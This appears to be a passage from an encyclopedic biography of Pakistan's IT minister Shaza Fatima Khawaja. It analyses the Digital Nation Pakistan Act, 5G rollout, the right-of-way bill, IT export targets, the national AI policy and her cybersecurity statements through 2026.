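| National Digital Commission | The prime minister (chair), four chief ministers, seven federal ministers, five heads of public agencies, and the Authority's chairperson as secretary | Approves the national plan and orders public bodies to follow it |
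| Pakistan Digital Authority | A chairperson and two members, whom the prime minister appoints for five years | Writes the plan, sets standards and checks compliance |
| Oversight Committee | The IT minister (convenor), three senior civil servants, an official from the state investment council and four private-sector members | Reviews the Authority's work and finances for the Commission |

The National Digital Masterplan is a programme for putting public services and whole sectors, such as health and farming, on compatible digital systems. A public body that ignores it first receives a notice and a deadline from the Authority. If the body still does not comply, the Authority reports it to the Commission, which can order a remedy or grant an exception.

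The assembly's committee slightly changed the balance of power. The original bill made the IT minister vice chairman of the Commission, able to stand in for the prime minister, according to the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Report of the Standing Committee on the Digital Nation Pakistan Bill, 2024* (2025). The committee made her an ordinary member, so the Commission cannot meet without the prime minister. It also cut the minimum number of meetings from four a year to two and replaced renewable four-year terms at the Authority with a single five-year term. Members who cannot be reappointed have less reason to please the prime minister, but the prime minister can still remove them for recorded reasons.

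Three-quarters of the Commission must be present, which means 14 of its 18 members. If all four chief ministers stayed away, the rest could still decide national policy, but only if every one of them attended.

#### Identity and data-sharing

Under the Act, the National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA), which issues Pakistan's identity cards, also issues each person's digital identity. Citizens could use it to prove who they are to any public service online. A "data exchange layer" would connect those services, so that one office could check a record held by another without asking the citizen for a paper copy. Private firms could also connect to public services through this layer without giving up their confidential data.

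Khawaja argued that this would put government services on people's phones and end queues at offices. The Press Information Department's *Approval of the Digital Nation Pakistan Bill 2025* (2025) also reports her claim that it would make government more transparent, help businesses and give ministers better data for decisions. Samaa TV reported that when PTI members objected in committee that the bill would gather everyone's data in one place, she called this a misconception and said that no agency, including NADRA, held centralised data.

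The Act supports her on storage, because it requires each agency to keep control of the data it holds. But the critics' worry applies even without a single database. If tax, health and property records all carry the same digital identity, an official with access to enough of them can assemble a full picture of a person. The government also advertised the benefits of linking records, and its plans included a tax system that would automatically track large purchases and property registrations, according to Nukta's *Pakistan unveils 'Digital Nation' bill to modernize government services*.

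#### Privacy, courts and central control

The most serious objection was that Pakistan had no comprehensive data protection law. *Digital Nation Pakistan Bill 2024*, an analysis by the Pakistani rights group Digital Rights Foundation, argued that parliament should have passed one first, given earlier large leaks of official data. The ministry was already drafting such a law. Section 28 lets the Act override other laws, except those that protect citizens' data rights. The exception is sensible, but it offered little protection without the main data law. Khawaja told the committee that cybersecurity would improve after the masterplan was in place.

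Section 19 went largely unmentioned in the debate, though it deserved attention. It allows the Authority to seek information from "any person", regardless of other laws, on any matter it considers relevant to its smooth functioning. The means of enforcement apply to public agencies, so the section will most likely be used to make departments cooperate, but its wording is much broader.

Section 29 bars courts from questioning or suspending decisions made under the Act. The Digital Rights Foundation said this removed any remedy for abuse of power. An ordinary law cannot take away the constitutional review powers of Pakistan's High Courts, so the clause probably blocks less than its wording suggests. It would still make a challenge slower and more expensive. Another clause protects officials from legal action unless someone proves bad faith or serious misconduct beyond reasonable doubt, the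 standard for a criminal conviction.

The foundation also doubted that the Oversight Committee could be independent if the IT minister chaired it. This criticism is hard to answer, because Khawaja would lead the review of the Authority and then sit on the Commission that received it, and the prime minister, who chairs the Commission, would choose the committee's private-sector members. Hamza reported in *Pakistan approves Digital Nation Bill despite resistance from Khan’s party* that Omar Ayub Khan, the PTI's leader of the opposition, called the law a surveillance system and said that the government cared more about tracking citizens than fixing their internet. Nothing in the Act authorises the interception of messages or the filtering of websites, so calling it a surveillance system goes too far. But after the events of the previous August, people had little reason to trust the government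 with more of their data.

Even the finance minister, Muhammad Aurangzeb, questioned the need for new bodies when the state was trying to close dozens of old ones, according to the Digital Rights Foundation. There is still a reasonable case for them, since departments and provinces with separate systems need someone to set common standards, and existing technology boards had not done so. Sharif evidently approved of Khawaja's work, because he promoted her to Federal Minister 29 days after the Act became law.

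## Federal Minister for IT and Telecommunication since 2025

Khawaja became a Federal Minister on 27 February 2025, when President Asif Ali Zardari swore her in. The Cabinet Division recorded that she ceased to be a Minister of State the same day. Sharif did not allot portfolios to the new ministers until 7 March, according to Dawn's *Portfolios assigned to new cabinet inductees*, so she formally had no portfolio for eight days before receiving the one she had held before. Some accounts therefore date her promotion to March. *New ministers get portfolios, Pervez Khattak made PM’s aide on interior affairs* (Yousafzai, 2025), for example, described her as "elevated" only then.

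Khawaja was the only woman among 12 new Federal Ministers in an expansion that took the cabinet from 21 members to 43. Only she and Ali Pervaiz Malik moved up from Minister of State. Dawn's *Austerity takes a back seat as cabinet swells* (2025) contrasted the expansion with the government's promises to cut spending. Khawaja still held the office on 1 December 2026.

### Carrying out the Digital Nation Pakistan law

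The Digital Nation Pakistan Act took effect in January 2025, but the Pakistan Digital Authority had no members until August. Khawaja chaired the committee that recommended candidates, according to ProPakistani's *Govt Establishes Pakistan Digital Authority* (2025). Sharif appointed Sohail Munir as chairperson and Muhammad J Sear as a member, each for five years. Dawn reported that the third seat was still empty.

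The National Digital Masterplan took much longer. In March 2026 Khawaja told the National Assembly that the Authority would prepare it. The provinces had not finished giving their views by mid-May, and Ahad Cheema, the economic affairs minister, hoped they would before the June budget, according to the Press Information Department's *Government Aims to Complete Provincial Consultations on NDMP Before Budget* (2026). On 28 September Cheema said the government was "advancing" the plan, according to Radio Pakistan's *Govt advancing national digital master plan* (2026). An entry that month in an international policy database, OECD's *Pakistan Digital Authority (PDA)* (2026), lists the plan's adoption as a future result. The National Digital Commission had therefore probably not approved the masterplan 20 months after the Act became law. That September, however, Khawaja said at LEAP, a technology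 event in Riyadh, that Pakistan had already laid its digital foundation, according to News Makers' *Pakistan Rapidly Building Robust Digital Ecosystem* (2026).

Khawaja was not in charge of the plan, despite her higher rank. Cheema and Tauqeer Shah, an adviser in the Prime Minister's Office, chaired the May meeting, where Khawaja and Munir briefed them. Cheema also chaired the September meeting on the Authority.

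On 8 October 2026 Sharif told all federal ministries to digitise their data and supply it to a central data centre, according to The Express Tribune's *PM orders ministries to push digitisation* (2026). He said that gathering useful data from every sector in one place would help the economy, and credited data-sharing with the success of a fuel subsidy for poorer people.

That seems to conflict with Khawaja's earlier statement to the assembly's IT committee that the fear of everyone's data being in one place was a misconception. Both can be true if the centre only hosts data that each agency still controls, as the Act requires. But an intruder or a dishonest official could do far more damage at one central site than in a single ministry, so the opposition's objection looks stronger now than it did in 2025.

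In March 2026, Khawaja promised the assembly "zero compromise" on privacy and said the government wanted to empower citizens, not monitor them. She referred to Pakistan's data protection laws, but *Pakistan strengthens digital transformation & cybersecurity framework*, a report of her answers by the state news agency APP, does not name any. In June 2026, her ministry released for public comment a draft policy on governing official data.

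The most visible result so far is e-Office, a system that moves government files electronically. Khawaja told the assembly that it had cut the time to process a file from 25 days to about four, though these figures are the government's own. She called the federal government paperless in a 2025 interview, but by March 2026 she was calling it "largely paperless", with parliament, the courts and 42 federal departments still moving over.

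In July 2026 the ministry began planning its restructuring and a ten-year digital roadmap. Bilal (2026), in *IT Ministry Makes Another Attempt to Lead Pakistan's Digital Economy*, reports that consultants would look for overlapping functions, review the ministry's staffing and recommend changes to the government's rules of business. The finance minister had questioned the need for new digital bodies before the Act passed. Eighteen months after it passed, the ministry was seeking help to clarify who was responsible for what, and a second long-term plan alongside the unfinished masterplan could easily add to the confusion.

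### 5G and mobile service

On 5 March 2026, Khawaja told the assembly that Pakistan's 274 MHz of mobile spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry calls and data, was too little for its population. An auction on 10 March would add about 600 MHz. She said that if the auction succeeded, 5G would reach five major cities by the end of the year.

The auction added 480 MHz of spectrum, according to her written answer of 15 May in the National Assembly of Pakistan's (2026) record of debates. This was a fifth less than she had forecast, but it brought the total to about 754 MHz, 2.75 times the earlier amount. The auction raised about $509 million, according to Freedom Network's *Digital Pakistan Monitor* (2026), a monthly digest of Pakistani press reports.

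Her answer predicted that 4G speeds would rise from 4 megabits per second (Mbps) to nearly 20, and that early 5G would reach up to 50. The 4 Mbps is a poor starting point for the comparison, because it is the regulator's minimum and all four operators already exceeded it. The same answer gives their results:

| Operator | Network availability (minimum 99%) | Calls completed (minimum 98%) | Average data speed (minimum 4 Mbps) |
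|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 98.07% | 98.97% | 5.86 Mbps |
| Telenor | 98.10% | 99.06% | 11.64 Mbps |
| Ufone | 97.60% | 99.18% | 5.04 Mbps |
| Zong | 96.86% | 98.56% | 4.89 Mbps |

Every operator fell below the minimum for network availability. The answer nevertheless describes "overall compliance" and a "marginal" effect from power cuts. Zong's figure is equivalent to about 23 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, while the standard allows about seven.

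The operators are not wholly to blame. Khawaja's answer lists long power cuts, severed fibre cables, difficult terrain and stolen batteries and fuel. According to Freedom Network, a Senate subcommittee heard of more than 9,200 thefts and acts of vandalism in 11 months, affecting 16 per cent of the country's mobile infrastructure. But the PTA has not been a harsh regulator. In five years it sent operators 43 show-cause notices, which demand an explanation for a suspected breach, and the resulting penalties totalled Rs 68.9 million, about Rs 1.6 million per notice. The deputy speaker took Khawaja's answer as read, and members of the assembly moved on to questions about universities without pressing the point.

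According to the answer, 5G was spreading from "capitals to additional cities", but the answer included no city names or dates. New rollout obligations require 1,000 sites a year, a fifth of them in new locations. About 97 per cent of Pakistan's 57,044 mobile base stations already had 4G, so better power supply and stronger links between towers may matter more to most users than additional towers.

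Khawaja said in March that only 16 per cent of towers had a fibre connection and that the government wanted to raise this to 60 per cent. In an answer in May, she put the share at 20 per cent and promised 35 per cent. The lower target probably covers only what operators must do under their new obligations, but she did not explain the difference.

In October 2026 she reported that the Universal Service Fund had laid more than 13,000 kilometres of fibre, finished 158 projects and invested $1 billion, according to Radio Pakistan's *Shaza highlights progress on Digital Nation Pakistan agenda* (2026). These totals probably cover the fund's whole existence, most of which came before she was minister. The national statistics bureau's figures are better evidence of recent progress. Freedom Network notes that they show domestic internet connections rising from 1.9 million in 2024 to 5.1 million in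 2026.

#### The right-of-way bill

Khawaja's attempt to speed up fibre-laying caused the worst political trouble of her time as Federal Minister. In June 2026, the government took a telecom amendment bill to the Senate. It would have allowed fines of up to Rs 50 million on any owner or tenant who obstructed or delayed a telecom company's right of way. The maximum fine equalled almost three-quarters of the penalties that operators had paid under those 43 notices.

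People on social media attacked Khawaja personally over the bill, and a Senate committee deferred it. Her ministry replied that it would not permit companies to take land by force or enter private property without authorisation. Dawn called the bill poorly written "at best", and the Pakistan Peoples Party, whose votes the government needed, refused to support it without detailed scrutiny and changes. Raza Rabbani, a senator from that party, complained that the National Assembly had passed it without scrutiny.

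A panel under the law minister then proposed major changes to the wording, while insisting that the bill still protected owners' consent. Khawaja listed slow approvals among the causes of poor service in her May answer, so companies do need a quicker way to get permission. But if the government had always meant to protect consent, it should have said so plainly in the bill. Senators were still arguing over the bill in late June.

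### The $25 billion export target

According to her profile on the ministry's website, Khawaja is leading a plan to raise annual IT exports to $25 billion in five years. The ministry gives no start date, but it still calls her Minister of State in one passage of the profile, so the target probably dates from 2024 or early 2025 and is due in 2029 or 2030.

Freedom Network reported that IT exports reached a record $4.18 billion in the first 11 months of the 2025–26 financial year, which ended in June. At that pace, the full-year total would be about $4.56 billion. Exports would then have to grow by 53 per cent a year for four years to reach $25 billion in 2029–30. Even very good growth of 25 per cent a year would take them to only about $11 billion.

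The industry is growing, and Khawaja can fairly point to a record, but Pakistan will almost certainly miss the target by a wide margin. Freelancers working from home brought in more than $1 billion of the 11-month total. In June 2026 the assembly's IT committee complained that the Karachi IT Park, a large state project to support the industry, had reached no significant milestone nearly five years after its launch.

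That September, Khawaja told a group of young women that the government wanted Pakistan to produce technology as well as consume it, according to Radio Pakistan's *Shaza reaffirms commitment to make Pakistan a technology producer* (2026). The women had just completed a training programme run by Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Khawaja also said young Pakistanis were as good as the best professionals anywhere. The report gives no target for what the country should produce.

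### The national AI policy

The federal cabinet approved a National AI Policy in 2025. The policy has six pillars, including infrastructure, innovation, training, and the safe and ethical use of AI. Khawaja called it "groundbreaking and revolutionary" in the assembly in March 2026. She said it would address misinformation, privacy, children's safety online and bias in AI systems. In APP's account, she gave no figures for training or investment by which to judge the policy.

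Implementing the policy depends partly on the new Pakistan Digital Authority. The OECD says the authority's mandate includes AI standards, oversight and compliance, but warns that it has limited capacity and unclear overlaps with existing regulators. The ministry's planned ten-year roadmap also covers AI governance, so in mid-2026 the ministry was still deciding how to organise the work.

Khawaja has been more specific about the benefits. In her 2025 interview she proposed chatbots, trained on reliable government data, that would answer citizens at any hour in local languages. They would work by voice, WhatsApp or text message so that people with basic phones could use them, and staff at service counters could use them for visitors. She called them "game changers if built right". The risks she listed in the assembly, as APP reported them, did not include lost jobs. That is a serious omission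 for a minister with an export target, because The Express Tribune warned in June 2026 that AI threatened Pakistan's $3 billion outsourcing business, including its call centres and entry-level IT work.

### Her account of how she makes policy

Khawaja told GovInsider, a publication about government technology, that she legislates "with the least advantaged citizen in mind" (*Shaza Khawaja, Federal Minister of IT & Telecommunication, Government of Pakistan*). Her ministry first looks at similar countries and consults experts and the provinces. It then invents typical users, maps the steps each would take to get a service, and ranks possible projects by cost, scale, legal obstacles and contribution to the economy. Once work starts, it tracks how many households a project connects, how many women use it, whether disabled people can use it and whether people can afford it.

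She named the Digital Economy Enhancement Project as her most important work of the year. The project is meant to build the digital identity and data exchange layer set out in the Act, along with a common way to make payments. She also described a teacher in the village of Gokina who began livestreaming lessons once fibre and 4G arrived. She said girls there who had lacked a science teacher after grade six had gone on to engineering universities.

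The method is sensible, and one outside measure is consistent with it. The gap between men and women in mobile phone ownership fell from 37 per cent in 2024 to 27 per cent in 2025, the largest improvement in any country that the mobile industry body GSMA surveyed. The ministry can claim only part of the credit, since prices and family attitudes also matter. The right-of-way bill is harder to reconcile with her account. If the ministry had worked through how the law would affect a tenant or a small landowner, it would probably have foreseen the objections.

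### Cybersecurity and children online

Khawaja spoke about cybersecurity more than any other subject in the autumn of 2026. At a seminar in late October, she urged people to watch for fake calls, cloned phone numbers and bank fraud but to keep using digital services, according to News Makers' *Shaza Fatima Khawaja Calls for Unified Approach Against Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). Dunya News' *Securing digital systems is government's top priority* (2026) reported that on 24 November she called data protection a matter of national security and said technology had become central to warfare.

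The Express Tribune's *Cybersecurity key to achieving Digital Pakistan vision* (2026) covers a more technical speech Khawaja gave at Air University in Islamabad. She said Pakistanis made 3.7 billion retail payments between January and March 2026, 92 per cent of them digitally, and had downloaded the national identity app more than 18 million times. Encryption protects these systems, but future quantum computers might break some of the methods now in use. She asked the country's cybersecurity research centre and academy to study how to move to methods that could withstand such computers.

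She also listed what the government had done. The cabinet approved an information security framework on 10 August 2026, which sets minimum standards and provides for central monitoring. In September a national committee approved a 90-day plan to apply the framework. The plan must end by the end of December and includes setting up provincial emergency response teams for cyberattacks. However, Khawaja had told the assembly in March that such teams already existed at both federal and provincial levels. Either she overstated the position then, or the provincial teams were too few or too weak.

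Khawaja also pointed to Pakistan's place in the top tier of a 2024 United Nations cybersecurity index, up from 79th in the previous edition. The index scores countries on their laws, institutions and training, which do not show how well systems resist attack. In June 2026 hackers reportedly broke into the property and water billing system of Islamabad's city authority and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. Pakistanis filed more than 77,000 cybercrime complaints in the first five months of 2026.

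On 1 December she told a Senate committee that what Radio Pakistan called the "firewall and web management system" continued to protect the country's digital infrastructure. The head of the PTA had rejected the word "firewall" in 2024, but it has evidently become acceptable. Radio Pakistan's report still does not mention content blocking.

Khawaja was more liberal about children's access to social media. On 28 October she rejected calls for a complete ban, according to Radio Pakistan's *Shaza Fatima stresses need to safeguard children in virtual world* (2026). She wanted technology companies to check users' ages reliably, enforce their existing protections for teenagers and design their services to be safe from the start. She also called for awareness campaigns in rural areas. Reliable age checks can require all users, including adults, to provide identity documents or a face scan, a privacy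 problem that the report of her speech does not mention.

She argued mainly that bans drive children to unregulated platforms through VPNs. Farieha Aziz had made much the same argument against the restriction of X in 2024.
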